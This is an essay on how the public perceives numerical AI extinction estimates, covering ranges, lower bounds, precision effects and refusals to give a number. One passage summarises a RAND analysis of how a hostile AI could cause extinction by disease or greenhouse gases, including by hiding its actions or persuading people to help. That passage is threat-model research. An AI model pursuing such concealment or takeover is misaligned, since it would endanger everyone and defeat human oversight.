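AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* of the 2020 experiments that expressing uncertainty numerically to the public "is fine". That is a fair summary for official statistics, but these measure the present by a known method, and their ranges are mostly narrow. Doubling the width of the unemployment range made no detectable difference to trust, perhaps because few readers know how wide such a range ought to be, whereas a range of 10 to 90 percent is obviously wide. *Uncertainty communication, trust and health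 promotion* suggests that people may prefer narrow ranges to wide ones when looking for guidance.

Forecasts are closer to the case of AI, and with forecasts a range can increase trust. Teigen reports that Susan Joslyn and Jared LeClerc found that people trusted an interval more than a single predicted value for both weather and climate. This is probably because people already know such predictions are inexact. Social psychologist Lauren Howe points out in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?* that someone who hears that tomorrow's high will be 67°F expects a temperature near 67. But few people have thought about the margin of error in an unemployment figure, so a range gives them a new reason for doubt.

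Howe and her colleagues tested predictions of sea-level rise on a representative sample of 1,174 American adults (Stanford News, *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm*, 2019). One group read that the oceans would rise about four feet over the next century. A second also read a worst case, and a third read both a best case of one foot and a worst case of seven. Compared with the single estimate, the full range raised the share of people who reported high trust in scientists by 7.9 percentage points, but adding only the worst case did not raise it.

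Half of the participants then also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways. This removed the benefit. The share reporting high trust was 4.9 points lower than among people who had read only the single estimate. Education and party made no difference to these results. People seem to accept uncertainty more readily when scientists can put limits on it.

The experiment favours including the low end of the range when warning about AI, even though it weakens the alarm. "It could be as high as 50 percent" resembles the worst case alone, while "probably around 15, but it could be 5 or 50" resembles the full range. The parallel is imperfect because Howe's participants read about how high the sea would rise, not how likely it was to rise. Sea-level scientists can also derive their limits from measurements and physical models. A listener who objected to how a single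 AI estimate was produced can object to the 5 and the 50 for the same reason.

### Why "more than 10 percent" sounds like little more than 10

Hubinger and Coxon gave a minimum, "more than 10 percent", which literally covers any higher figure up to 100. But people don't usually take such statements literally, because, as the philosopher Paul Grice argued, listeners expect speakers to be as informative as they can. If Hubinger thought the chance was 60 percent, he could have said "more than 50", so listeners conclude that he probably doesn't think it's that high.

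Cummins, Sauerland and Solt (2012), in *Granularity and scalar implicature in numerical expressions*, measured this effect. They recruited 1,200 people online and showed them a sentence from an imaginary newspaper report about attendance at a public meeting. People who read that "more than 100" had attended typically put the highest plausible number at about 150, and their median single estimate was 110. For "more than 110" the upper limit was 127.5, and for "more than 93" it was 100. Many participants looked for the next round number the newspaper could have used. Since 100 is rounder than 93, the next equally round number is further away.

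If people treat percentages in the same way, "more than 10 percent" will suggest something between 10 and 15 or 20. In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, put his own p(doom) above 80 percent. Had he said "more than 10 percent", it would have been true, but listeners who made this inference would have badly underestimated his figure. The inference also depends on the listener believing that the speaker knows more than the bound reveals. That is reasonable for attendance at a meeting, but a speaker estimating the risk of extinction may have no upper limit in mind. Listeners who take a safety researcher for an expert may still assume that there is one.

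Cummins and colleagues predicted that the inference would be weaker if someone had already mentioned the number, because the speaker might simply be repeating it. Two further experiments supported this. Hubinger was agreeing with Coxon, who had already said "more than 10 percent". Someone who followed the exchange therefore had less reason than someone who saw only the headline to think that Hubinger had picked 10 because his own estimate was close to it.

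Surveys create a similar problem when analysts choose the threshold for reporting answers. *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 researchers in which 48 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. A respondent who answered 90 percent counts the same as one who answered 10. Readers could understandably picture half the field clustered just above 10 percent, because the figure is based on the analysts' threshold and omits the respondents' actual estimates.

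Bounds also affect which speakers appear to agree. According to Teigen, two people who both say "more than" seem closer in opinion than two people who say "more than" and "less than", even when the two limits are compatible. One person who believes 12 percent and another who believes 80 percent can both say "more than 10 percent" and seem to agree. Two people who both believe 15 percent will seem to disagree if one says "more than 10 percent" and the other says "less than 20 percent".

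The choice of limit also affects which reasons people think of. When people read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size, they mostly suggested reasons for it to melt. When they read "under 50%", they mostly suggested reasons for the melting to slow down, though both phrases fit a 40% chance. Stating a minimum therefore makes a warning more emphatic while appearing merely cautious. It addresses the complaint about false precision, but it leaves out an upper limit and provides no figure that anyone could score or average with others.

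### Hinton's disclaimer

Harford reports that in a 2026 BBC interview, Hinton called a p(doom) of 10 percent "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

A sensible person might believe a figure that Hinton calls "not unreasonable", but Hinton himself may not. He could have said the same of 5 percent or 30. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him as putting his personal estimate at "more than 50 percent" in 2024, and he has also given 10 to 20 percent. These statements may be compatible if the lower figures allow for the views of colleagues who worry less, but a listener who hears only one of them can't know that.

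His disclaimer answers the critics more fully than rounding or giving a range would. In it, he concedes to those who reject all such figures that nobody has a sound basis for one, and he is open about the lack of a method. Critics could still ask why he gave a number at all. One defence is that 10 percent at least shows he doesn't consider the danger negligible.

The experiments suggest that such a disclaimer lowers trust. It resembles the storm-surge statement that scientists couldn't quantify the damage, and it expresses uncertainty in words, which reduced trust the most in the tests by van der Bles and colleagues. Hinton did at least choose the better phrasing, since "nobody really knows" places the uncertainty outside the speaker. Teigen cites a study in which people trusted a manager who said "it is very uncertain" more than one who said "I am very uncertain".

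Lower trust isn't always bad. If nobody can give a sensible estimate, people should trust the 10 percent less, and van der Bles and colleagues make a similar point about official figures. The harm is greater if people also stop trusting the speaker on matters the speaker understands. In van der Bles and colleagues' experiments, trust in the source fell less than half as much as trust in the number. Howe's participants, however, rated the scientists themselves, and trust in them fell.

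### Warnings without a number

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published the Statement on AI Risk, a single sentence that says reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no probability for critics to dispute, which also allowed people with very different estimates to sign it. Among the signatories quoted in If Anyone Builds It, Legg had said 5 to 50 percent, the forecaster and former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo 70 percent, and Hendrycks more than 80 percent.

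That breadth is also a weakness, because someone who puts the risk at 5 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent may agree that the danger deserves priority but disagree completely about what is worth giving up to avoid it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war suggests a rough scale, but governments spend very different amounts on those two dangers. The sentence also contains no argument, so it doesn't answer people who object to the method.

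Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction by AI for more than two decades, wants people to exchange something other than probabilities. The forum post *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* reproduces his objections. He argues that the chance of doom depends on what people do, so a single figure leaves out the most important part. Two people who give the same figure may have entirely different ideas of how the catastrophe would happen. Most people are untrained in calibration, and forcing an intuition into a number may distort it. In practice, he thinks, people treat p(doom) like an astrological sign, as part of their identity, which makes it harder to think calmly about the underlying questions.

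He would ask instead what minimum policy a person thinks is necessary and sufficient to prevent extinction. An answer such as "a permanent halt, enforced by a treaty between the United States and China" shows a lot about how the speaker thinks AI works. One commenter under the post supports this by describing a dispute about free speech that made no progress until the two people discussed specific rules for social media, on which they quickly agreed.

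Other commenters found the question harder to answer than the one it was meant to replace. It doesn't specify whose policy it means, and it leaves out measures that would help without being sufficient. The main problem is that no policy prevents extinction with certainty, so respondents need to know whether "prevent" means reducing the risk to 50 percent, 10 percent or 1 percent. One commenter remembered Yudkowsky saying elsewhere that he would accept any solution that brought the chance of doom down to 50 percent. Another compared the question to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within fifty years. Several policies would have made an invasion less likely, but deciding which were sufficient would have required choosing an acceptable level of risk. Yudkowsky's question therefore still depends on the probability he wanted to remove,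 even if nobody has to state it.

Declining to give a number also allows other people to supply one. If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book Yudkowsky co-wrote, corrects Hinton for attributing to Yudkowsky a confidence of 99.999 percent, a figure the page calls "insane". The same page has a long list of p(doom) figures, with a footnote criticizing the habit of trading them. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, partly avoids this problem by explaining his refusal. When an interviewer asked for his p(doom), he said that he wasn't particularly confident in his answer and that the custom of asking for quick numbers "falsely implies that they matter more than they do". His reply explains why he gives no number but doesn't indicate how worried he is.

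A team at RAND, a research organisation, left out the odds and asked whether extinction by AI was possible at all. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the physical scientist Michael Vermeer explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They assumed that an AI wanted to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. A collapse of civilisation didn't count, because survivors might rebuild.

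The team thought that even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to continue the species. A combination of engineered diseases could come closer to killing everyone, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, but a few hundred million tonnes of much stronger greenhouse gases, which people already know how to make, could leave the planet uninhabitable.

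The team concluded that extinction would be very hard to cause but not impossible, and couldn't happen by accident. An AI would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help or hide what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed.

This approach best answers the complaint about method, because a biologist can dispute the claim about isolated communities and a chemist can check the quantity of gas. It also meets Cantrill's demand that people who warn of extinction explain how it would happen. The advice it produces, such as monitoring the manufacture of those gases, doesn't depend on a probability. Harford favours this kind of thinking for the same reason.

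The RAND method can't distinguish a possible scenario with a one in ten chance from one with a one in a billion chance. It also covers only dangers the team thought of. Vermeer mentions people who fear that a superintelligent AI would use new technology such as nanotechnology, but the team analysed three familiar threats. To estimate how likely an AI is to acquire all four capabilities, someone would have to estimate the probability of each and multiply them, as Carlsmith did with his six premises.

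Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development because he thinks people shouldn't give up its benefits to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". Whether he is right depends on how likely the catastrophe is. Almost everyone would agree with him if the odds were one in a billion, but many would not if they were one in ten. He describes the mechanisms in detail but doesn't say which of these odds is closer to his own view.

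## When an exact number makes a speaker seem expert

In arguing against public extinction probabilities, Gold assumes that people take a safety researcher's number for an expert estimate, but Gold had no data on this. Psychologists have run many experiments on how people react to exact figures, though mostly with prices, distances and deadlines. They find that an exact figure often makes a speaker seem better informed, but only under certain conditions.

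### Why "115 minutes" sounds better informed than "two hours"

The usual explanation comes from Paul Grice, whose work also explains why "more than 10 percent" sounds like little more than 10. Grice thought people in conversation expect each other to follow four rules: to say only what they know to be true, to give as much detail as the listener needs and no more, to stay relevant, and to speak simply. People often break these rules, but listeners interpret them as if they were trying to follow the rules.

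Zhang and Schwarz (2012), in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, apply the rules of conversation to exact figures. Suppose a friend driving from another city says she will arrive in two hours. Her host won't worry if she takes two and a half. But if she says "115 minutes" and is half an hour late, the host starts to wonder what has happened. The host has assumed, probably without noticing, that she had a reason for choosing the more awkward phrase and wouldn't give details she couldn't back up, so she must know the route well enough to be right within a few minutes. Similarly, a listener who hears "16.7 percent" may conclude that the speaker has some way to tell 16.7 from 16 or 17.

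Zhang and Schwarz gave 90 marketing students an announcement about a construction project and asked them to mark the earliest and latest likely completion dates on a calendar. Students who read that the project would take "1 year" marked dates 140 days apart. The gap was 105 days for "12 months" and 84 days for "52 weeks". In a similar test, 267 people on a university campus imagined waiting for a car repair. They allowed a window of 24.8 days when the dealer estimated "1 month" and 20.6 days when the dealer estimated "30 days".

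These windows, which people inferred for themselves, differ a good deal from the ones the rounding convention predicts. By that convention, "52 weeks" covers a single week and "1 year" covers a whole year. The students' window for "52 weeks" was twelve weeks wide, only 40 percent narrower than their window for "1 year". They evidently combined the wording with what they knew about building projects, which tend to run late. If people treat probabilities the same way, writing "1 in 6" as "16.7 percent" will make the estimate seem somewhat firmer, but nowhere near 28 times as firm, as the rounding convention would imply.

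### When listeners ignore the digits

On Grice's account, exactness should impress people only when they think the speaker knows the subject and is being honest. In another of Zhang and Schwarz's experiments, 128 people read that a car maker would release a new type of car in "2 years" or in "104 weeks". Half read that the news came from the company's chief research officer, who had a reputation for good planning, and the others read that it was a rumour from a fan website. Everyone then estimated how long the delay would be if the launch was late.

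| Source of the news | "2 years" | "104 weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Chief research officer | 17.6 months | 9.6 months |
| Rumour on a fan website | 17.4 months | 13.8 months |

Exact wording from the research officer cut the expected delay almost in half. The smaller difference for the rumour could easily be due to chance. The explanation also requires the effect of exact wording to depend on the source. The evidence for that fell just short of the usual standard for expected delay (p = 0.08), but met it when people rated how likely the car was to launch on time.

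The effect of an exact number also depended on the speaker's honesty. Sixty-five people imagined a power cut that a company promised to fix within "4 days" or "96 hours". If the company had a long record of trustworthiness, people gave a 49 percent chance that power would return in the last 24 hours before the deadline when they read "96 hours", and 26 percent when they read "4 days". If the company had repeatedly falsified its financial reports, the unit had no detectable effect.

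A year later, Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, compared a human source with a machine. They asked 112 Americans to guess what retailers paid for a DVD drive that sold for $30 or $29.75. When the price came from a retailer, people guessed $8.20 below the round price and $4.70 below the exact one. The difference was 0.82 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. When a computer program appeared to look up the price, people guessed $7.60 below the round price and $8.10 below the exact one, a difference no larger than chance would produce.

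Zhang and Schwarz conclude that people read meaning into digits chosen by a person but not into digits calculated by a program. Another possible explanation is that the program, unlike the retailer, reported an average of three shops' prices, and people may not expect an average to be a round number. Both explanations suggest that someone who knows that 16.2 percent is a survey mean has little reason to be impressed by the decimal. The risk is greater when a speaker gives the figure without its source. It is harder to guess how people take the AIRO dashboard's 12.3 percent, because the language models behind it also write explanations, and readers may treat them more like people than like a price-checking program.

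### Choosing the adviser who said $63

Listeners may also prefer exact speakers as advisers. InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence* describes two experiments by Alexandra Jerez-Fernandez, Ashley Angulo and Daniel Oppenheimer (2014). In the first, 187 undergraduates read answers to ten questions and rated people who gave answers such as "2,611 miles" as more confident than people who gave answers such as "2,600 miles". In the second, 163 paid participants played a game modelled on *The Price Is Right*, in which contestants guess what products cost. They saw audience members suggest round prices, such as $60, or more exact ones, such as $63. They then preferred the audience members who had given more exact prices as advisers for later rounds.

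This comes close to what Gold fears, since the players gave more influence to people whose only visible merit was giving unrounded numbers. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that a clever charlatan could use false precision to create an illusion of expertise. But the players knew almost nothing else about their advisers. Someone who hears Hinton give an extinction probability on television also knows that he helped invent the technology, and can hear how sure he sounds.

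Exactness seems to matter less when listeners have more context. Beltrama, Solt and Burnett (2022), in *Context, precision, and social perception*, showed people short scenes in which a character said a journey took "forty-nine minutes", "fifty minutes" or "about fifty minutes". In their second, larger experiment, they recruited 960 people and excluded 150 who failed a comprehension check. The rest rated the character on seven-point scales for intelligence, articulateness, confidence and trustworthiness. Exact speakers averaged 5.16, speakers who used a plain round number 5.06, and those who said "about" 4.90.

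The gap in ratings between the exact and the plain round number was small enough to be chance, except when the character was trying to persuade someone, when it grew to a quarter of a point. People who warn about extinction are usually trying to persuade, so an exact figure might make them seem slightly more expert. The word "about" lowered speakers' ratings by roughly as much as an exact number raised them in the persuasion scene. Speakers who used exact numbers also seemed more pedantic.

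### Exact starting figures

A number can affect listeners even if they don't accept it. People estimating an unknown quantity often start from a figure they have just heard and tend to adjust it too little, which psychologists call anchoring. Janiszewski and Uy (2008), in *Precision of the anchor influences the amount of adjustment*, found that people adjust even less when the starting figure is exact. They attribute this to how people picture numbers rather than to what people think of the speaker. Someone who starts from $5,000 may adjust in steps of a hundred dollars, while someone who starts from $4,998 may adjust in steps of one or ten. If both take the same number of steps, the second person ends up closer to the starting figure.

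Replication Index's *Estimating Reproducibility of Psychology (No. 111)* (2018) reviews the experiments one by one. The early ones were small, with 43, 85 and 45 participants, but the differences were large. The test statistics from the 85-person experiment imply an effect of about one standard deviation. Janiszewski and Uy also analysed 12,581 home sales and found that the exactness of the asking price had a detectable effect on the selling price, but it accounted for only about 0.2 percent of the variation that the rest of their model left unexplained. Sellers who choose exact prices may also differ from other sellers in ways the model missed.

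When other researchers repeated one of the experiments with about 120 people, those who saw exact figures again adjusted less, by a little under half a standard deviation. The original experiment had also found that exactness made more difference when people had a stronger reason to adjust, as the theory of mental steps predicts, but the replication found no sign of this. FORRT's *Precision of the Anchor Influences the Amount of Adjustment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the result as a success because the central claim held up. Replication Index calls that a coding mistake, because the missing result was the one the experiment had set out to show. The central claim, that people stay closer to exact figures, matters more for the argument about false precision, but the reason they do so is less certain.

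Zhang and Schwarz modelled their DVD experiment on one of Janiszewski and Uy's, and the result counts against mental steps as the whole explanation. If people picture $29.75 on a finer scale, they should do so wherever the price comes from, but the effect disappeared when it came from a program. Zhang and Schwarz think that both processes may operate, and that people don't bother to picture a number in detail when its digits seem uninformative.

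Knowing about the effect may not protect people from it. Thorsteinson (2021) ran three studies of negotiations that opened with an exact offer, such as $4,983, or a round one, such as $5,000. The exact offers drew smaller counteroffers in all three, even when people knew that exactness was a bargaining tactic. *The Too-Much-Precision Effect* reports five negotiation experiments in which very exact opening offers worked on amateurs but backfired with professionals.

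For extinction probabilities, this suggests that listeners who think a number is too high might settle on a figure closer to the one they heard if it was "16.7 percent" than if it was "about 15 percent". The difference would probably be small compared with the effect of hearing either number instead of 0.38 percent.

### Whether exact answers are more accurate

If people who give exact answers know more, listeners are right to trust them. In *Number Preference, Precision and Implicit Confidence*, Welsh, Navarro and Begg (2011) tested this by showing 40 people a list of 40 facts, each containing a four-digit number that didn't end in zero. After a short break, participants typed answers to questions about 20 of the facts and rated their confidence in each answer. Welsh and colleagues measured precision by the number of zeros at the end of an answer, so 4,127 counted as more precise than 4,130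 or 4,100.

About half of the participants' answers ended in a zero, although none of the correct answers did. Most people seem to have rounded when they were unsure. Welsh and colleagues calculated how strongly each person's precision correlated with their confidence and with their accuracy, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Precision was a fair guide to confidence, with an average correlation of 0.42, but a poor guide to accuracy, with an average of only 0.22. If precision and accuracy jointly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a correlation of 0.22 means that the more precise of two answers by the same person is also the more accurate about 57 percent of the time.

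Even this weak relationship helps only a listener who can compare several answers from one speaker. Seven of the 40 participants never rounded, and their average error was 23.3 percent, against 12.6 percent for the others. They were also slightly less confident. Welsh and colleagues suspect that these participants filled in the last digits more or less at random when they couldn't remember them. Seven people are too few to establish a rule, but they show why someone who hears a single exact number from a stranger can't tell whether the stranger remembers the answer or never rounds.

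Welsh's participants chose their own digits, but the decimals in 16.7 and 16.2 percent result from arithmetic and don't indicate how confident a speaker is.

### Numbers instead of words

The experiments described so far compare exact numbers with rounder ones. But Gold objects even to "10%", which is already round, and wants no number at all, so a better test of that objection is to compare a probability in numbers with the same probability in words. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, did this with 407 national security professionals, most of them American military officers, and 3,017 members of the public. (Friedman also led the 2018 study of the 888,328 tournament forecasts.) They wanted to test a fear they call "illusions of rigor", which had led intelligence agencies to avoid numbers. If the fear is justified, people who see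 numbers should be more willing to act on thin evidence and less interested in collecting more.

In one scenario, ISIS was holding three American aid workers hostage, and special forces had rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that it was "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected compound and "very likely" that troops could then bring them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65 and 80 percent. Two other scenarios involved a drone strike and help for local forces fighting an insurgency. Participants rated their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information, each from 1 to 7.

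| Participants | Scenarios | Change in support for acting when numbers replaced words |
|---|---|---|
| 208 security professionals | All three | −0.10 (not significant) |
| 199 other security professionals | Hostage rescue only | −0.81 |
| 1,458 members of the public | All three | −0.45 |

Numbers made people more cautious or made no detectable difference. They also increased people's desire for more information, by almost a full point among the 199 professionals. Friedman and colleagues say their results "roundly contradict" the fear that numbers create an illusion of rigor.

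The contradiction is less complete than that, because the words and numbers may not have meant the same thing to participants. In the rescue scenario, analysts called it "unlikely" that troops would hurt civilians in the verbal version and put the chance at 35 percent in the numerical one. But according to a review that Friedman and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, people typically take "unlikely" to mean about 16 percent, "likely" 69 percent and "very likely" 85 percent. On those readings, the operation had a 59 percent chance of saving the hostages in the verbal version and 52 percent in the numerical version, where it was also more than twice as likely to harm civilians. Participants did see a diagram that placed the phrases in order on a scale, which may have narrowed the gap. Still, some of them may have turned against the rescue because the numbers described a worse plan.

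Both versions also told participants that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information, a warning that headlines about extinction rarely include. The experiment therefore shows that people can see a number without trusting it too much when someone has just told them how weak the evidence is. It is less informative about how they react to a "10%" with no warning.

It is also unclear which choice is the risky one with AI. In the scenarios, acting meant sending soldiers into danger, and the cautious choice was to wait. Someone who fears extinction sees building more powerful AI as the risky action, while Narayanan and Kapoor see a law restricting it as the action that needs justifying. If numbers make people cautious, both sides could expect to benefit from using them.

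### What numbers do to the person who gives them

Friedman and colleagues found more support for a different worry about the people who make the estimates. In a second experiment, 1,561 members of the public and the 208 professionals from the first table judged how likely various statements were to be true, including one about whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. A few of the statements were forecasts. Some participants answered in percentages, and others chose one of seven phrases from "remote" to "almost certain". To compare the two kinds of answers fairly, Friedman and colleagues replaced each percentage with the average value of the phrase that covered it.

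Professionals who used percentages had Brier scores 14 percent worse than those who used phrases, and among the public the difference was 11 percent. The percentage users did worse because they were overconfident. Among professionals, their estimates were on average 26 percentage points away from an even chance, compared with 19 for those who chose phrases. Most of the difference in scores came from the weakest participants, and among those who scored better than the median, scores were about the same in both formats. With other ways of converting phrases into numbers, the gap ranged from 4 to 11 percent.

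An estimate is overconfident in this sense if it is too far from 50 percent in either direction. The finding therefore applies as much to a sceptic's 0.01 percent as to Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. It also suggests that asking every podcast guest for a p(doom) will produce more extreme opinions than the guests would have expressed in words, especially from those who are bad at estimating probabilities. Friedman and colleagues think training could correct much of this.

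### Credibility before and after the outcome

In *When unlikely outcomes occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark (2019) found that forecasters who called an event unlikely lost the least credibility when it happened if they had given a number, whether a single figure or a range. But Collins and Mandel (2019) report in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* that Jenkins and colleagues had found no significant difference between the formats when people did not yet know the outcome. This is some evidence that a number does not lend authority by itself, though Collins and Mandel doubt that it is strong, because participants had read only a short scenario and so had little basis for judging anyone.

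Collins and Mandel asked 258 people to imagine consulting a financial adviser about a stock. The adviser said either that a large rise was "unlikely" or that it had "about a 20% chance". If the stock then rose, people gave more credit to the adviser who had used a number. If it didn't, they gave more credit to the one who had said "unlikely", by 0.8 standard deviations.

People can judge a forecast of extinction only if extinction doesn't happen, because otherwise nobody will be left to judge it. If people are still alive when Coxon's ten-year deadline passes, many will conclude that the warning was wrong, even though a 10 percent chance of extinction meant a 90 percent chance of survival. On this evidence, a person who had called extinction "unlikely but possible" would keep more credibility than one who had said "10 percent".

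### Election forecasts in France

Even listeners who trust a probability may misunderstand what it measures. Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, studied this with 2,934 French adults just before the 2022 presidential election. *The Economist* had published a forecast in three forms: each candidate's expected share of the vote, their probability of reaching the second round, and a description of that probability in words. The researchers showed each person none, some or all of these, then asked what share of the vote the candidates would get.

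People who saw only the expected vote shares lowered their estimate of Emmanuel Macron's vote share by almost five percentage points, which brought it closer to the result. People who saw only the probabilities raised their estimate by about as much, making it less accurate than that of people who had seen no forecast. Macron's high chance of reaching the second round seems to have made them expect a high share of the vote. Among people who saw both, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and these people became better at naming the two candidates who would reach the second round.

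French voters who saw probabilities gave wider ranges for the possible vote shares of Macron, Marine Le Pen and Valérie Pécresse. The probabilities confused the voters more than they impressed them, since an illusion of exact knowledge should have made them more certain about the result. Listeners could misread an extinction probability in a similar way, for example by taking a 10 percent chance that everyone dies to mean that AI will probably kill a tenth of humanity. Barnfield and colleagues' results make this mistake plausible, but their study didn't test for it. Speakers could easily copy their remedy by stating both the probability and what would happen.

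### From prices to extinction

A shopkeeper can know the cost of a DVD drive to the cent, so customers reasonably suspect that an exact price reflects knowledge. Listeners who hear an exact probability of extinction first have to believe that anyone could know it. Exact digits may well impress those who do, who are like the people who heard about the new car from the chief research officer. The rest are more like the people who read the rumour on the fan website. Exact digits therefore probably add to a speaker's existing authority but do little for a speaker who has none. Gold's complaint about Hubinger fits this, because it is Hubinger's position at Anthropic that makes his number sound like a finding. But Hubinger would keep most of that authority if he gave the same warning without a number.

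Exact digits also need to be relevant to the listener's question. In 2013 Zhang and Schwarz told people that the fifth-best shooter in American professional basketball scored with either 50 or 50.2 percent of his shots. Those who heard 50.2 guessed an average of 47.3 percent for the eighth-best player, compared with 41.0 percent for those who heard 50. The extra decimal made no reliable difference to guesses about the player ranked 108th, although hearing either figure changed those guesses by eight points or more. Similarly, an estimate may sway someone deciding whether governments should take extinction seriously, but the decimal probably won't, because they don't need to know whether the figure is 16 or 16.7.

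Oppenheimer warns financial advisers that specific answers are easier to get wrong, and that research on legal cases suggests people become more sceptical of someone who was confident and mistaken. An adviser who promises a return of 6.4 percent will be found out within a year if the true figure is 4, which gives advisers a reason not to add digits they can't support. The warning doesn't apply to estimates of AI extinction risk, because nobody will ever find out that 16.7 percent should have been 12.

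## When an exact number makes a speaker seem to overreach

In 1990 the Norwegian psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen asked people to choose between a precise estimate and a vaguer one that contained it. If one person says that a town has between 20,000 and 21,000 inhabitants and another says between 15,000 and 30,000, the second must be right whenever the first is, so the vaguer statement is at least as likely to be true. Yet people found the precise estimate more believable. When others were asked which statement they would be more sceptical about, they also chose the precise one. Teigen calls this the preciseness paradox.

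People probably understood the two questions differently. When asked what is believable, they think about the speaker, and someone who can narrow a population down to a thousand sounds well informed. When asked what makes them sceptical, they look for ways the statement could be wrong, and a narrow estimate is more likely to be wrong. A researcher who asks only one of these questions will conclude that exactness helps credibility if it is the first and hurts it if it is the second, even if participants hold the same opinions. Most of the experiments in which exact figures made speakers seem expert asked something close to the first question, such as how confident the speaker was or who would make a good adviser.

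People's judgments of forecasters also depend on the question they are asked. In a lecture, *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*, Teigen recalls asking people about two oil forecasters. One said it was "possible" that the price would reach $20, and the other said it was "not quite certain". Two-thirds thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. But when Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, two-thirds said the first forecaster had been more right. An audience could likewise think that a speaker who says "16.7 percent" has studied the subject carefully, and still doubt that figure more than "about 15 percent".

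### Where people expect exactness

The psychologists David Budescu and Thomas Wallsten proposed a congruence principle, under which a statement should be as precise as the event's uncertainty allows. If listeners apply it, a speaker will lose credibility by giving an exact figure for something nobody can calculate, and will seem ignorant by being vague about something easily measured.

In *The appeal of vague financial forecasts*, Du, Budescu and colleagues (2011) analysed eleven years of company earnings forecasts and found that firms with less predictable earnings were more likely to give a range. In three experiments, investors liked slightly imprecise forecasts best and liked them less as the range widened. Du and colleagues think investors first decide whether the subject calls for a single figure or a range, and then want the narrowest range that seems reasonable.

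The evidence is much weaker for rounding, which is closer to the choice between 16.7 and 17 percent. Buchanan and Piercey (2023), in *Forecast Rounding, Forecast Uncertainty, Managers' Language, and Investors' Judgments*, showed people sales growth forecasts that were either rounded (10 percent) or precise (9.73, 10.00 or 10.27 percent). They expected people to invest more readily when companies in uncertain markets rounded their forecasts and companies in predictable markets didn't. Their first experiment, with business students, partly supported this, but two more, one with online workers and one with business students, did not. Many readers may not see a rounded number as a sign of uncertainty.

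How much exactness people want also depends on the field. According to Teigen, most people expect precision in medicine but not in political forecasting. Rude, Fox and Hershfield (2023), in *Evaluating Point and Range Predictions Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, suggest that this depends on whether an outcome seems knowable or random. They asked 199 participants about two basketball games, one already played and one due that evening. For each game, participants judged five people's estimates of the total points. The narrowest estimate was exactly 203 and the widest was 140 to 260. For the finished game, participants thought better of people who gave narrower estimates. For the coming game, they preferred moderately wide ranges.

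In another experiment, Rude and colleagues had 299 people compare a single estimate with a range for an investment, a contractor's bid and a climate projection. The researchers also asked them whether the outcome was knowable in advance given enough information, whether well-informed people would agree on it, and whether it could turn out differently on similar occasions. The more random and less knowable people thought the outcome was, the more they preferred the range, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.43.

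Lay listeners probably see extinction by AI as closer to political forecasting than to medicine, because well-informed people plainly disagree about it and it depends on what companies and governments decide over many years. But some may see it as an engineering question, like whether a bridge will hold, and expect the answer to have been calculated. The way a speaker describes the danger could encourage either view. When Rude and colleagues showed 700 people a share's performance as relative changes instead of absolute ones, which makes it look more random, people leaned further towards job candidates who gave a range for its future price.

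These experiments concern quantities such as prices and scores. An extinction probability already expresses uncertainty, so a listener might take "16.7 percent" as an admission that the speaker doesn't know, and never ask how the speaker could be so precise.

### A cancer risk of 2 percent or 1.867 percent

The closest test used percentages for a serious personal risk. Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2011), in *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable*, asked American adults aged 30 to 70 to imagine visiting a website that calculates kidney cancer risk. The 3,422 people who completed the study answered questions about real risk factors, but the website then gave each of them a lifetime risk chosen at random. Some saw 2 percent, and others saw a figure with one, two or three decimals that was slightly higher (2.1, 2.13 or 2.133) or slightly lower (1.9, 1.87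 or 1.867).

People rated how believable the number was from 1 to 6 and moved a slider to show how large the risk felt. They then saw a second estimate from another website, given to a different number of decimals, and compared the two. About ten minutes later, after an unrelated survey, they had to recall both numbers, with no advance warning.

| Decimals | Average believability (1–6) | Found it highly believable | How large the risk felt (0–1) | Recalled it exactly | Recalled it to within half its value |
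|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.35 | 52% | 0.21 | 93% | 96% |
| One | 4.24 | 45% | 0.24 | 83% | 94% |
| Two | 4.21 | 45% | 0.23 | 70% | 95% |
| Three | 4.19 | 42% | 0.26 | 43% | 94% |

People found the whole number most believable and remembered it best. The share who found it highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher than for the other versions. The risk also felt larger with decimals, with no detectable difference between figures above and below 2. Witteman and colleagues speculate that more digits make a number seem bigger. If the same holds for AI, decimals could make a warning slightly more frightening but slightly less believable.

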